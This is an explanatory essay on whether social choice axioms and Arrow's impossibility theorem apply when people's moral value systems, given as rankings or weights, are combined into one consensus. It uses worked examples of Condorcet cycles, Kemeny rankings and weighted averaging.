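# Whether social choice axioms carry over to aggregating moral values, and which value-specific properties might replace them

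## What is a value system, and what does it mean to combine several into one?

Social choice theory studies how a group gets from what its members think or want to one collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry lists votes, preferences, judgements and measures of welfare as possible inputs. In an election, for example, the inputs are ballots and the result is a winner. Theorists compare methods mainly by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom is a requirement on the method, such as that the result should not depend on who cast which ballot. Much of the field consists of working out which axioms one method can satisfy together.

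Moral values are a more recent kind of input. Researchers on value alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with the moral values people want to uphold, first have to know what those values are, and people differ about them. City governments face a similar problem in participatory budgeting, where residents propose projects and vote on how to spend some public money. In Paris, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population, and participants in such schemes tend to be better off than their neighbours. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) proposes to correct for the residents who don't take part by using a model of what the whole city values. It cites earlier work by Serramia and others, which found on real data that a budget based on both the votes and such a model satisfied participants and non-participants alike. Building such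 a model requires a way to combine many people's moral outlooks into one.

### Values, judgements and weights

A value is a standard, such as security or liberty, by which people judge actions good or bad. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the fullest formal definition. It gives each value a judgement function, which assigns every action a number from -1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The number can change with the context.

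In the full definition, each value has two such functions, one for doing an action and one for not doing it. At the scene of a road accident, helping scores +1 under benevolence and failing to help scores -1. The product of the two scores for any action must be zero or less, so a value cannot count both doing something and not doing it as good. Zero is allowed, so giving a kidney to a stranger can score +1 under benevolence while keeping the kidney scores 0. The examples that follow use only the function for doing an action.

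A value system is a set of values with their judgement functions, plus some account of which values matter more. This account may be a set of comparisons between pairs of values, a complete ranking, or weights that add up to 1.

For example, a town might be considering two proposals, to install street cameras and to open the park at night, with only security and liberty at stake. Ana gives security a weight of 0.6 and liberty 0.4. Ben gives security 0.3 and liberty 0.7. They agree on how well each proposal does on each value.

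| Action | Under security | Under liberty | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install street cameras | +0.8 | -0.5 | 0.28 | -0.11 |
| Open the park at night | -0.3 | +0.9 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Each score is a weighted sum. Write $w_v$ for the weight of value $v$ and $j_v(a)$ for its judgement of action $a$; then

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_v w_v \, j_v(a).$$

For Ana the cameras come to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (-0.5) = 0.28. She favours both proposals, the cameras more strongly, while Ben favours the park and opposes the cameras. Abia and colleagues do not commit to this or any other formula. The weighted sum is the simplest candidate, but it rests on the moral assumption that enough security can make up for a loss of liberty. Someone who thinks that certain liberties should never be traded for security would want a different formula.

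Weights also hold more information than a ranking does. With these judgements, the cameras beat the park only if security has more than 0.56 of the total weight. A resident who gives security a weight of 0.51 ranks it first, as Ana does, but prefers the park. So a ranking of values alone often doesn't settle what a person should do.

### Where value systems come from

People don't keep an explicit list of how much weight they give each value. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) calls the process of finding out what people value "value inference" and divides it into three steps, each with its own question.

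1. Identification: which values are relevant in this context? Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up general lists of human values, but these are too broad for most practical decisions. For traffic planning, security matters and tradition hardly does.
2. Estimation: how does each person prioritise the values? Questionnaires invite hypothetical answers that match real behaviour poorly, so Liscio and his co-authors prefer to infer priorities from what people choose and how they justify it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, follow that plan with citizens who both make choices about a policy and explain their motives.
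3. Aggregation: what consensus do the individual value systems yield for the group?

Social choice axioms apply only to aggregation. They take the members' value systems as given, so they can't detect mistakes made in earlier steps. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, in a consultation on COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system is far from the society's. The list of values may lack one that she cares about, her behaviour may have been misread, or the aggregation may need another look. An axiom would help to find the fault only in the third case.

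### Combining them

A profile is a list of value systems, one from each member. An aggregation rule is a function that maps each possible profile to a single value system, called the consensus value system. If $\mathcal{VS}$ is the set of all value systems and there are $n$ members, the rule is written $F: \mathcal{VS}^n \to \mathcal{VS}$. The consensus has the same form as each member's value system, so the town can use it to score proposals just as Ana uses hers.

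The most obvious rule averages the weights. For Ana and Ben that gives security 0.45 and liberty 0.55, and the consensus scores are 0.085 for the cameras and 0.36 for the park. Other rules exist, but in 2025 Abia and colleagues knew of only one published specifically for value systems, the ℓp rule, which picks the consensus with the smallest total distance to the members.

Averaging was easy because Ana and Ben share their judgement functions. Chloe has the same weights as Ana but believes that the footage will leak and make residents less safe, so she scores the cameras -0.4 under security. Her total for the cameras is -0.44, while Ana's is 0.28, even though both give the same importance to the same value labels. Real disagreements look like this too. Abia and colleagues mention two people who both put security first, one of whom wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control.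 Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a polluting factory that one person defends and another opposes, both appealing to the good of the community.

The designer of the rule can let members keep their own judgement functions, but the rule then has to combine judgements as well as weights. If members hold opposite views, the combined judgement may be one that nobody holds. Alternatively, the designer can impose a single judgement function for each value. This leaves only the weights to combine, but the function may misdescribe what some members mean by that value. Abia and colleagues also consider splitting a contested value, so that "public security" and "private security" are listed separately. Another option they consider is to leave a value out of the consensus if members disagree too much about its meaning, and to accept an incomplete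 result.

### The axioms

The requirements in the table are the classical ones, restated for value systems. "Favours" means that the action's score is above zero.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value-level unanimity | If everyone ranks one value above another, so does the consensus. | All members put honesty above tradition, so the consensus does too. |
| Action-level unanimity | If everyone's value system favours an action, so does the consensus value system. | Ana and Ben both favour opening the park, so their consensus must favour it. |
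| Independence, for rankings | The collective order of two values depends only on how members order those two. | Ana moves tradition from last place to first; the group's order of security and liberty stays as it was. |
| Independence, for weights | A value's collective weight depends only on the weights members give it. | Ben shifts weight from liberty to tradition; the collective weight of security stays the same. |
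| Anonymity | Exchanging the members' names does not change the result. | Ana and Ben trade value systems, and the consensus is the same. |
| Neutrality | Exchanging the values' names changes the result only by the same exchange. | Every member swaps security and liberty, and the consensus swaps them too. |
| Monotonicity | If a member moves a value up and nothing else changes, the value does not move down in the consensus. | Ben comes to rank security higher, and security does not fall in the group's ranking. |
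| Non-dictatorship | No member's ranking becomes the group's ranking whatever the others think. | Ana cannot settle the order of values alone in every profile. |

Some of these axioms imply others. In a group of two or more, anonymity rules out a dictator, because a rule that always obeyed Ana would give a different result if she and Ben traded places. Unanimity appears twice because a value system has both values and actions to rank, while an ordinary election has only candidates. In principle, one could restate most of the other axioms for actions too, and a rule may satisfy an axiom for values but not for actions, or the reverse.

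Axioms that look harmless individually can also conflict with one another. The most famous example is Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* entry, the theorem implies that groups cannot in general base their decisions on a common preference.

### The claim that the classical axioms mostly do not fit

Abia and colleagues doubt that this list is the right one for values. In the longer manuscript, they write that classic social choice properties may apply in some cases, but that in most cases researchers will have to generalise them or formalise new properties centred on moral values. In the shorter version, they contrast work on preferences, which emphasises axioms such as monotonicity and independence, with work on value systems, which in their view prioritises ethical properties and design criteria that depend on the application.

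Their main reason is that standard preference aggregation ignores the internal structure of the options, whereas a value contains a judgement function, and people rank values in order to decide what to do. A rule could therefore produce a reasonable ranking of values that leads to decisions hardly any member would have made. They propose a new property, minimal decision divergence, which says that the consensus should lead to decisions as close as possible to those the members' own value systems lead to.

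That is a good reason to check each axiom again, but it does not show that most of them fail, and the paper does not go through them one by one. It acknowledges that the ℓp rule meets some classical properties in very special cases. It also counts satisfying formal social choice properties as an advantage of aggregation over deliberation, in which citizens reach a shared position through discussion. The claim that the axioms "mostly need generalising or replacing" is therefore best treated as a conjecture until each axiom has been checked.

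### Tastes and values, interests and judgements

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded social choice theory, included moral values in it, though people often describe the theory as dealing only with what someone happens to like. The inputs in his *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) are people's orderings of social states, where a social state is a full description of who has what, who does what work and what the community does collectively. A person may order these states by any standard, such as having more than the neighbours or equality of incomes. Arrow used "tastes" for a person's ordering by their own consumption, and "values" for the ordering that results once they add general standards of equity. He held that the ordering by values is the one that chiefly matters for the social good, and noted that markets register only tastes.

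Arrow did not think the line between tastes and values was sharp. The pleasure a person takes in a neighbour's well-kept lawn differs little from the pleasure he takes in his own, and no formal test can separate a man's dislike of factory smoke over his grounds from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. Arrow argued that counting only the smoke in social policy, as most people would, is itself a value judgement, and that a general theory has to include people's "values about values". Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, later gave such second-order opinions their own place by separating a person's views about which social rankings are acceptable from the person's views about how the group should combine its members' tastes. They put unanimity among the views about combining, so a person who insists on an axiom is already expressing a value.

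Still, Arrow's values are finished orderings of social states, not the values in a value system. In the town, Ana's verdict that the cameras are better than the park corresponds to such an ordering. Arrow's framework doesn't include her weights for security and liberty or her judgements of each proposal. Abia and colleagues are therefore right that the classical theory leaves out this structure, although it included moral content from the start.

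In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between combining people's interests and combining their judgements. Gravel and colleagues treat it as a restatement of Arrow's distinction. The two are similar, but Sen's was about the group's task. He objected to using one general framework for all social choice problems, and he thought Arrow's framework was inadequate for interests in particular, because it does not allow comparisons of how much different people gain or lose. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) still described the field as relating group decisions to both the views and the interests of the members.

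The case for an axiom can depend on whether the group is combining interests or judgements about what is right. If Ana and Ben are reporting interests, it is natural to ignore their names, as anonymity requires, because each has one life to be affected. If they are giving judgements, somebody may ask whether the better-informed judge should count for more, and anonymity then needs a defence, perhaps from political equality. How much a person stands to lose matters a great deal when the group combines interests, but its relevance is much less obvious when the group combines judgements.

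Value systems seem to be judgements, but it is easy to argue about them as if they were interests. Abia and colleagues defend rules that give extra influence to outlying value systems with the example of replacing stairs with ramps, since few residents need ramps but those who do find their lives changed by them. This argument appeals to residents' interests. A value system that puts accessibility first expresses a judgement, and a resident who climbs stairs without trouble can hold it just as firmly.

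## Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply when people rank moral values?

Arrow's theorem applies to moral values just as it does to election candidates, provided that there are at least three values, that people may rank them in any order, and that the consensus has to be a complete and consistent ranking. Its proof doesn't depend on what people are ranking, so anyone who rejects its conclusion for values has to show that one of its assumptions is wrong for them.

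Suppose the town now has to consider fairness as well as security and liberty. Ana, Ben and Chloe submit these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | security | liberty | fairness |
| Ben | liberty | fairness | security |
| Chloe | fairness | security | liberty |

The obvious method is to compare the values two at a time and let the majority decide. Ana and Chloe put security above liberty. Ana and Ben put liberty above fairness. Ben and Chloe put fairness above security. These majorities form a cycle, so the town has no most important value, even though each resident's own ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They are not especially rare. Of the 216 ways three residents can rank three values, 12 produce a cycle.

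Arrow's impossibility result arises only when people rank three or more values. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only method that always picks a single winner and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity.

### The theorem

Replacing majority voting with something cleverer does not help, because Arrow proved that every rule has some fault of this kind. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, give a precise statement. With values in place of their "alternatives", it covers any group of two or more people who rank three or more values, with ties permitted. No aggregation rule for such a group can meet all five of Arrow's conditions. Three of them are already familiar: value-level unanimity, independence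 for rankings and non-dictatorship. (With ties permitted, a dictator is a member whose strict preferences always reappear in the consensus.) The other two are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a complete result for every profile of complete, transitive rankings. A ranking is complete if, for any two values, it puts one above the other or puts them level.
- Transitivity: if the consensus puts security at least as high as liberty, and liberty at least as high as fairness, it puts security at least as high as fairness.

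Majority voting violates only transitivity. Livson and Prokopenko also prove that any rule that meets the other four conditions will produce a cycle through all the values for some profile. If the town ranked ten values, some profile would leave none of them first or last.

A value system also contains judgement functions, and one might hope that this extra information would help. It cannot help while independence holds. A rule that let the residents' judgements of street cameras affect the order of security and liberty would be using something other than how members order those two values. (Weights raise a separate issue, because the theorem takes only rankings as inputs.)

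### Why a dictator appears

The standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for security over liberty if the consensus ranks security above liberty whenever all of the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. Grossi gives a full proof of this kind. The sketch here is a shorter variant that ignores ties in individual rankings.

1. Power over one pair of values spreads to all pairs. Suppose a group gets its way on security over liberty even when everyone outside the group disagrees. Let its members rank security first, liberty second and fairness third, and let everyone else put liberty on top. The consensus puts security above liberty, because the group gets its way, and liberty above fairness, because everybody agrees about that. By transitivity it puts security above fairness. But the outsiders were free to order security and fairness as they liked, and by independence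 nothing else affects that pair. The group is therefore decisive for security over fairness, and similar steps extend its power to every other pair.

2. Decisive groups can shrink. By unanimity, the whole town is decisive. Take any decisive group of two or more people and split it in two. Let one part rank the values as Ana does and the other part as Ben does, while everybody outside the group ranks them as Chloe does. Both parts put liberty above fairness, so the consensus does too. Now compare security with fairness. If the consensus puts security higher, Ana's part has got its way alone, since everyone else puts fairness higher. If it does not, fairness is at least level with security, and liberty, which is above fairness, must be above security. Only Ben's part wanted that. In both cases one part has beaten everybody else on some pair, and by step 1 it is decisive for all pairs.

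3. Each split leaves a smaller decisive group. In a town of any finite size the process ends with one person, and that person is a dictator.

The second step is Condorcet's cycle again, with groups in place of single residents. Three of the sketch's assumptions might not hold for moral values: that people can hold whatever rankings the argument needs, that the consensus has to order security and fairness somehow, and that independence holds, which both steps require.

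### Can people rank values in any order?

A town has reason to demand a rule that can handle every profile, even though it has only one profile at a time. The designer usually has to choose the rule before anyone has submitted a ranking, and the town will want to use it again in later years.

Some rankings are implausible, though. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) imagines three options that differ only in whether nobody, 10 babies or 100,000 babies suffer torture. It's hard to believe that a reasonable person would prefer the last option. He contrasts this with a choice between physical injuries, a substantial loss of liberty, and pain and suffering. People already disagree about how to order those harms, so any order seems possible. Ranking security, liberty and fairness seems much more like the second case.

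People's disagreements may follow a pattern that prevents cycles. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if one can place the options on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) illustrates this with a vote on the temperature of a room. Someone whose favourite is 20 degrees will prefer 22 to 24 and 18 to 16, and nobody likes both extremes better than the middle.

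This works because, of any three options on the line, the middle one is never anyone's last choice. Suppose liberty sits between security and fairness, and a majority puts security above liberty. None of these people puts liberty last, so they all rank security first, liberty second and fairness third. The same majority therefore puts security above fairness, so fairness can't beat security to complete a cycle. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. With an even number, ties can still make the majority ranking intransitive.

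A line can fit moral values only if every set of three includes at least one value that nobody ranks last among the three. The town fails this test because one resident ranks security last, another liberty and another fairness. It is also hard to see why any one of these values should lie between the other two.

A circle is more plausible. In his 1992 theory of basic human values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten values in a ring. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, tradition and conformity (which share a position), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite it.

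*Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle* (Peters and Lackner, 2020) studies rankings with this shape, though the uses it mentions are decisions such as scheduling and where to put a facility. A profile is single-peaked on a circle if, for each person, one can cut the circle somewhere and unroll it into a line on which that person's ranking is single-peaked. Because the cut can differ from person to person, majority preferences can again form cycles.

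Schwartz's own ring provides an example. Take three people whose favourite values are benevolence, power and stimulation, and suppose that each of them cares less about a value the more steps away it is. Their rankings of universalism, security and hedonism are then as follows:

| Favourite value | Ranks first (1 step away) | Ranks second (2 steps away) | Ranks third (4 steps away) |
|---|---|---|---|
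| Benevolence | universalism | security | hedonism |
| Power | security | hedonism | universalism |
| Stimulation | hedonism | universalism | security |

Two of the three put universalism above security, two put security above hedonism, and two put hedonism above universalism. Every ranking fits the ring perfectly, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports a much more general result by Peters and Lackner, that every possible pattern of pairwise majorities can arise from rankings that are single-peaked on a circle. They add that one can prove several impossibility theorems using only such profiles.

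Whether individual people's rankings follow Schwartz's ring closely has to be tested, because his theory describes tendencies across many respondents and one person's ranking can depart from them. The answer matters less for Arrow's theorem, since cycles would be possible even if every ranking fit the ring perfectly. Some narrower collections of rankings on a circle do avoid cycles, and *A family of Condorcet domains that are single-peaked on a circle* (2023) studies one family of them. To apply such a result to values, researchers would need evidence that people's rankings stay inside one of those collections, and Schwartz's theory alone gives no reason to expect that.

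### Do all values have to be comparable?

Many philosophers hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Some go further and hold that some pairs of values are incomparable, meaning that neither value matters more and the two don't matter equally. Ben may have no answer when asked whether fairness or security matters more.

Finding two values incomparable is different from ranking them equally. If Ben ranks fairness and security equally, then anything he ranks above fairness must also rank above security. If he finds them incomparable, he can rank liberty above fairness and have no view about liberty and security. Value systems already allow for this, since a member's account of which values matter more may consist of only a few pairwise comparisons.

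*Graph Aggregation* (2016) makes explicit that Arrow's theorem no longer applies if the consensus may also leave some pairs of values unranked. What Adler calls the Unanimity Rule then meets all the remaining conditions. It ranks one value at least as high as another if every member does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The rule is transitive, satisfies independence and anonymity, and has no dictator.

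It also gives the town no comparisons between values, because Ana, Ben and Chloe do not all agree about any pair. If they also ranked tradition, and all put it last, the consensus would be only that security, liberty and fairness each matter more than tradition.

Other rules that permit gaps have a related weakness. In the proof, decisive groups kept shrinking because the consensus had to order security and fairness one way or the other. If it can leave them unranked, neither part of the group has to be decisive, and the shrinking can stop before only one person is left. It stops at an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto. A dictator is the special case with one member. If any member puts security above liberty, the consensus cannot put liberty above security or level with it.

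John Weymark proved this in 1984 for members with complete rankings and a consensus that may be incomplete. He also showed that the oligarchy must include everyone if the rule satisfies anonymity and a stronger form of unanimity, on which one value beats another if somebody ranks it higher and nobody ranks it lower. The only possible rule is then the Unanimity Rule. Allan Gibbard had already derived oligarchies from different assumptions in 1969. He kept the consensus complete but required transitivity only of strict rankings, so security could be level with liberty, and liberty with fairness, while security was above fairness.

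Giving everybody a veto is fair, but in a large group it is close to useless. Suppose each of 1,000 residents independently has a 99 per cent chance of ranking benevolence above power. All 1,000 would agree only about once in 23,000 times. The rest of the time, the consensus would leave the two values unranked, even though nearly all the residents agreed.

A town might accept that some values can't be compared, but if it still wants to know which value matters most, Arrow's problem returns. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2008) extends Arrow's theorem to incomplete rankings under certain conditions, mainly that the consensus must have a clear top or a clear bottom. The values at that end may be tied, but they must be comparable with one another. *Graph Aggregation* contains a slightly stronger version, in which the impossibility still follows when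 the members' own rankings also have a clear top or bottom. Allowing incomparable values therefore avoids the impossibility only for a group that can do without both a most important value and a least important one.

### Advisers who disagree about morality

The conditions are easier to judge when someone gives moral reasons for them, as Adler does for a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. According to ideal-adviser theories, one option is morally better than another because a community of rational, well-informed and impartial advisers would prefer it. Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Michael Smith have defended versions of this view. If even these idealised advisers disagree, the theory needs a rule that turns their rankings into moral facts.

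Adler's advisers rank alternatives such as actions, institutions or whole possible worlds, and both their rankings and the final one may have gaps. He asks the rule to meet these conditions:

- If every adviser prefers one alternative to another, it is morally better. On this theory the advisers' preferences make up the moral facts, so the advisers can't all be wrong together.
- If every adviser ranks one alternative at least as high as another, it is at least as good.
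- Anonymity holds, because each adviser has an equal part in making up the facts. Adler notes that if the preferences were only evidence of moral facts, some advisers might be experts and anonymity would lose its justification.
- Independence holds.
- The same pattern of rankings gives the same result whatever the alternatives happen to be.

He then proves that, if there are more than two alternatives and the advisers might rank them in any way, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. The proof does not need the last condition. Under this rule, one alternative is better than another only if some adviser prefers it and every other adviser ranks it at least as high. If even one adviser disagrees, or finds the two incomparable, they are morally incomparable.

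This result is odd for ideal-adviser theories. Smith argues that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires, because a justification for a desire must be one that others could also accept. If he is right, combining the rankings is trivial. Adler doubts that rationality requires so much. A woman who favours equality, even when it greatly reduces overall well-being, might justify this by saying that it fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held, and that does not seem incoherent. But once Adler allows the advisers to disagree in any way, his theorem makes agreement necessary again, as a condition for comparing any two alternatives.

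Adler also considers narrower domains. If the advisers' rankings are complete and single-peaked, and the number of advisers is odd, majority voting meets every condition except possibly the last, which requires the same pattern of rankings to give the same result across sets of alternatives. Suppose that for every set of alternatives there is another set of the same size which the advisers might rank in any order. The Unanimity Rule is the only option for the second set, so the last condition makes it the only option for the first set too. Finding a line that makes rankings of one group of values single-peaked would therefore not be enough if the town wanted to treat all groups by the same standard.

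The mathematics carries over to residents who rank values because, like Arrow's, it doesn't depend on what is being ranked. The moral reasons carry over less well, because Ana, Ben and Chloe are not perfectly informed and may not be impartial, and on most views their agreement does not make anything true. Adler accepts that, on other accounts of moral facts, a whole community could be mistaken. If the town wants unanimity and anonymity, it will have to defend them on democratic grounds.

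### Giving up independence

Adler considers one indirect argument against independence, which is that the Unanimity Rule makes too many things incomparable. Dropping independence is in fact the usual way out of Arrow's theorem, and the standard example is a rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. To apply it, count the pairs of values that two rankings put in opposite orders, and call this number the distance between them. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the members' rankings. (The ℓp rule uses the same idea of a closest consensus for value systems.)

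Grossi works through an example with 60 voters, which he takes from Peyton Young. With values in place of his options, the profile looks like this:

| Ranking | Residents |
|---|---|
| security, liberty, fairness | 23 |
| liberty, fairness, security | 17 |
| fairness, security, liberty | 10 |
| fairness, liberty, security | 8 |
| liberty, security, fairness | 2 |

Majorities again form a cycle. Security beats liberty by 33 to 27, liberty beats fairness by 42 to 18, and fairness beats security by 35 to 25. The Kemeny consensus is liberty, fairness, security, which has the smallest total distance from the residents' rankings. It contradicts 18 residents on liberty and fairness, 25 on fairness and security, and 33 on liberty and security, for a total of 76. The next best ranking, security, liberty, fairness, has a total of 80, and the other four have totals between 86 and 104. The consensus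 breaks the cycle by overriding the narrowest majority, the 33 to 27 for security over liberty.

The Kemeny rule also violates independence in this case. Suppose all 60 residents move fairness to last place but keep their order of security and liberty. The cycle disappears, and the Kemeny rule now puts security above liberty, in line with the same 33 to 27 majority as before. The order of these two values has reversed only because people changed their ranking of fairness. How serious that is depends on the case for independence.

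The Kemeny rule meets Arrow's other conditions, since it accepts every profile, produces complete and transitive rankings, respects unanimity and treats all members alike. However, it can produce more than one ranking. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, each resident's own ranking has a total distance of 4 and the other three rankings have 5, so the rule returns a three-way tie. No rule that satisfies both anonymity and neutrality could pick a single strict ranking here, because the profile is symmetrical. Exact ties are less likely in large groups, but the town would still need a way to break them.

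Savaglio and Vannucci (2022), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation*, avoid Arrow's impossibility in a similar way. They keep transitivity and a basic form of unanimity but relax independence considerably. For an odd number of members, one of the rules they obtain is a generalised Kemeny rule. They also show that members cannot gain by misreporting their rankings if each has a single favourite consensus ranking and likes any compromise between that favourite and another ranking at least as much as the other ranking.

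If the values do lie on a line, giving up independence makes no practical difference. According to *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022), the Kemeny ranking of single-peaked rankings is itself single-peaked, and several other rules based on pairwise majorities agree with it, because those rules differ only in how they handle cycles. When there are cycles, the Kemeny ranking can be very hard to compute. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2016) traces this difficulty to the same majority cycles that are behind Arrow's theorem. The difficulty hardly matters for moral values, because a computer can check every possible ranking of ten values, about 3.6 million in all.

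Grossi also presents a second argument for the Kemeny rule. Suppose that a correct ranking exists and that members are trying to find it. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of ordering any two values correctly, and all their mistakes are independent of one another. The Kemeny ranking is then the one most likely to be correct. This argument suits people who think of value systems as judgements, but it needs strong assumptions. There has to be a fact about whether security matters more than liberty, and residents' mistakes have to be independent even if they grew up in the same town, read the same newspapers and went to the same schools.

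## Does the impossibility disappear when values carry weights instead of ranks?

The impossibility mostly disappears when values carry weights. If each resident divides a total weight of 1 among the values, the town can average the weights, and this method satisfies unanimity, anonymity and the version of independence that applies to weights. With at least three values, averaging is the only method that does. But it assumes that a weight of 0.3 from Ana means as much as a weight of 0.3 from Ben, an assumption that rankings don't need.

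These weights fit the three rankings that produced Condorcet's cycle:

| Resident | Security | Liberty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The averages tie, which is at least consistent. If Ana comes to care even more about security and changes her weights to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the averages become 0.40 for security, 0.28 for liberty and 0.32 for fairness, so security comes first. Nobody's ranking has changed, but security has moved from a tie with liberty to above it, which independence for rankings forbids. Averaging is therefore not a counterexample to Arrow's theorem, because it uses information that Arrow's conditions exclude.

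### The averaging theorem

Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Rational consensus in science and society*, studied problems in which each person's numbers must add up to a fixed total. Wagner (2009), in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*, summarises their result: under two simple axioms, only weighted averaging is acceptable. For moral values, the assumptions are these:

- There are at least three values. Members may divide a total weight of 1 among them in any way, and the collective weights also add up to 1.
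- Independence for weights holds.
- A value that everyone weights at zero gets a collective weight of zero.

It follows that each member $i$ has a fixed share of influence $c_i$, that these shares are never negative and add up to 1, and that the collective weight of every value is

$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n,$$

where $x_i$ is the weight member $i$ gives that value. Probabilities of mutually exclusive events also add up to 1, so the same mathematics covers them. Kevin McConway published a version for probabilities in 1981, and Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, gives a plain statement of that version.

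To prove this, let $x$ be the list of weights that members give to security, $y$ the list they give to liberty, and $\mathbf{1}$ a list of ones. By independence, each value has its own function $f$, which turns its list into a collective weight.

1. Let fairness receive whatever security and liberty leave over, and let any other values receive nothing. The collective weights add up to 1, so
$$f_S(x) + f_L(y) + f_F(\mathbf{1}-x-y) = 1.$$

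2. Now let every member transfer all their liberty weight to security. Liberty gets zero from everyone and so gets zero collectively, while fairness keeps the same list as before:
$$f_S(x+y) + 0 + f_F(\mathbf{1}-x-y) = 1.$$

3. Comparing the two equations gives $f_S(x+y) = f_S(x) + f_L(y)$. If $x$ is zero for everyone, this becomes $f_S(y) = f_L(y)$. The same argument works for any two values, so all of them share one function, and that function is additive: $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$.

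4. Additivity lets us split the collective weight into one contribution from each member. Half the weight from Ana makes half the contribution, a third makes a third, and so on for every fraction. Contributions can't be negative, so Ana's contribution never falls as her weight rises, and this rules out odd behaviour between the fractions. Her contribution is therefore a constant times her weight.

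5. If everyone gives a value their whole weight, all the other values get zero, so this one must get 1. The constants therefore add up to 1.

The proof doesn't assume neutrality, but neutrality follows from step 3, because every value turns out to have the same function. Three values are necessary because the proof holds fairness fixed while it merges security and liberty. With only two values and an odd number of members, the town could use the median, which is the middle weight when the weights are listed in order of size. The median weights for security and liberty would then always add up to 1, even though the median is not an average of any kind.

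Additivity also has a practical use. If the town splits security into two labels and each resident divides their old security weight between the two, the collective weights of the new labels add up to what security had before. The total therefore doesn't depend on how finely the town lists its values.

The conditions so far still allow dictatorships, since Ana's share can be 1 and everyone else's 0. Without non-dictatorship, Arrow's conditions allow only dictatorships, whereas here dictatorships are the extreme cases in a large family of rules. Adding anonymity rules out every weighted average except the equal one, in which each of the $n$ members has a share of $1/n$. The equal average also satisfies value-level unanimity, because if every member gives security a higher weight than liberty, security's average weight is higher too.

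The economist Michael Intriligator published an axiomatic characterisation of equal averaging. According to *Settling the Score* (2023), Rice pointed out in 1977 that it was wrong and proposed a correction.

A town that rejects anonymity needs a way to set each member's share. In the method of Lehrer and Wagner, and of the statistician Morris DeGroot before them, each member divides a total of 1 among the group according to how much they respect each person's judgement. Members then replace their own numbers with the average weighted by respect, and repeat. In a group of two, if Ana gives half her respect to Ben and Ben gives a quarter of his to Ana, they converge on a consensus in which Ana has a share of one third and Ben two thirds. Bradley doubts that this is a rational way to revise beliefs. He also raises a problem for aggregation in general: learning what others think often gives people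 a reason to change their own minds, so the inputs may change once the group has seen them. He includes value judgements among the opinions that can give others such a reason.

### Weights in whole points

The theorem assumes that a weight can be any number between 0 and 1, but real questionnaires use a limited scale. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a Dutch consultation on energy policy in which each participant distributed 100 points among six policy options. If a town asked about values in the same way and also wanted the consensus in whole points, the impossibility would return.

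The first three steps of the proof still work with whole points, so the rule has to be additive. Let $a_i$ be the number of points a value gets when member $i$ gives it one point and everyone else gives it none. If all members give a value 100 points, it gets $100(a_1 + \dots + a_n)$ points. This must equal 100, so the $a_i$ add up to 1. Since they are also non-negative whole numbers, one of them is 1 and the rest are 0, which means one member decides everything.

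Wagner reports the general result that any finite set of permitted numbers leaves only dictatorial rules. *Realistic Opinion Aggregation* (2012) connects this result with similar theorems about combining yes-or-no judgements. *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation* (Wagner and Shattuck, 2012) drops the condition about zeros. Without that condition, for scales such as 0 to 100 points, independence allows only dictatorships and rules that give the same result whatever anyone submits.

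The town can avoid this problem by collecting whole points and publishing a consensus with decimals, so that averaging works again. Rounding the published figures would bring the problem back. If each of three values gets an average of 33.33 points, rounding produces three 33s, and somebody has to decide which value receives the missing point. That decision can't depend on one value's points alone.

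### Is Ana's 0.3 the same as Ben's?

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when each person gives the options numbers that show how large the gaps between them are, as well as their order. He assumed that one person's scale has no fixed relation to another's, so the collective result must not change if anyone stretches or shifts their own scale.

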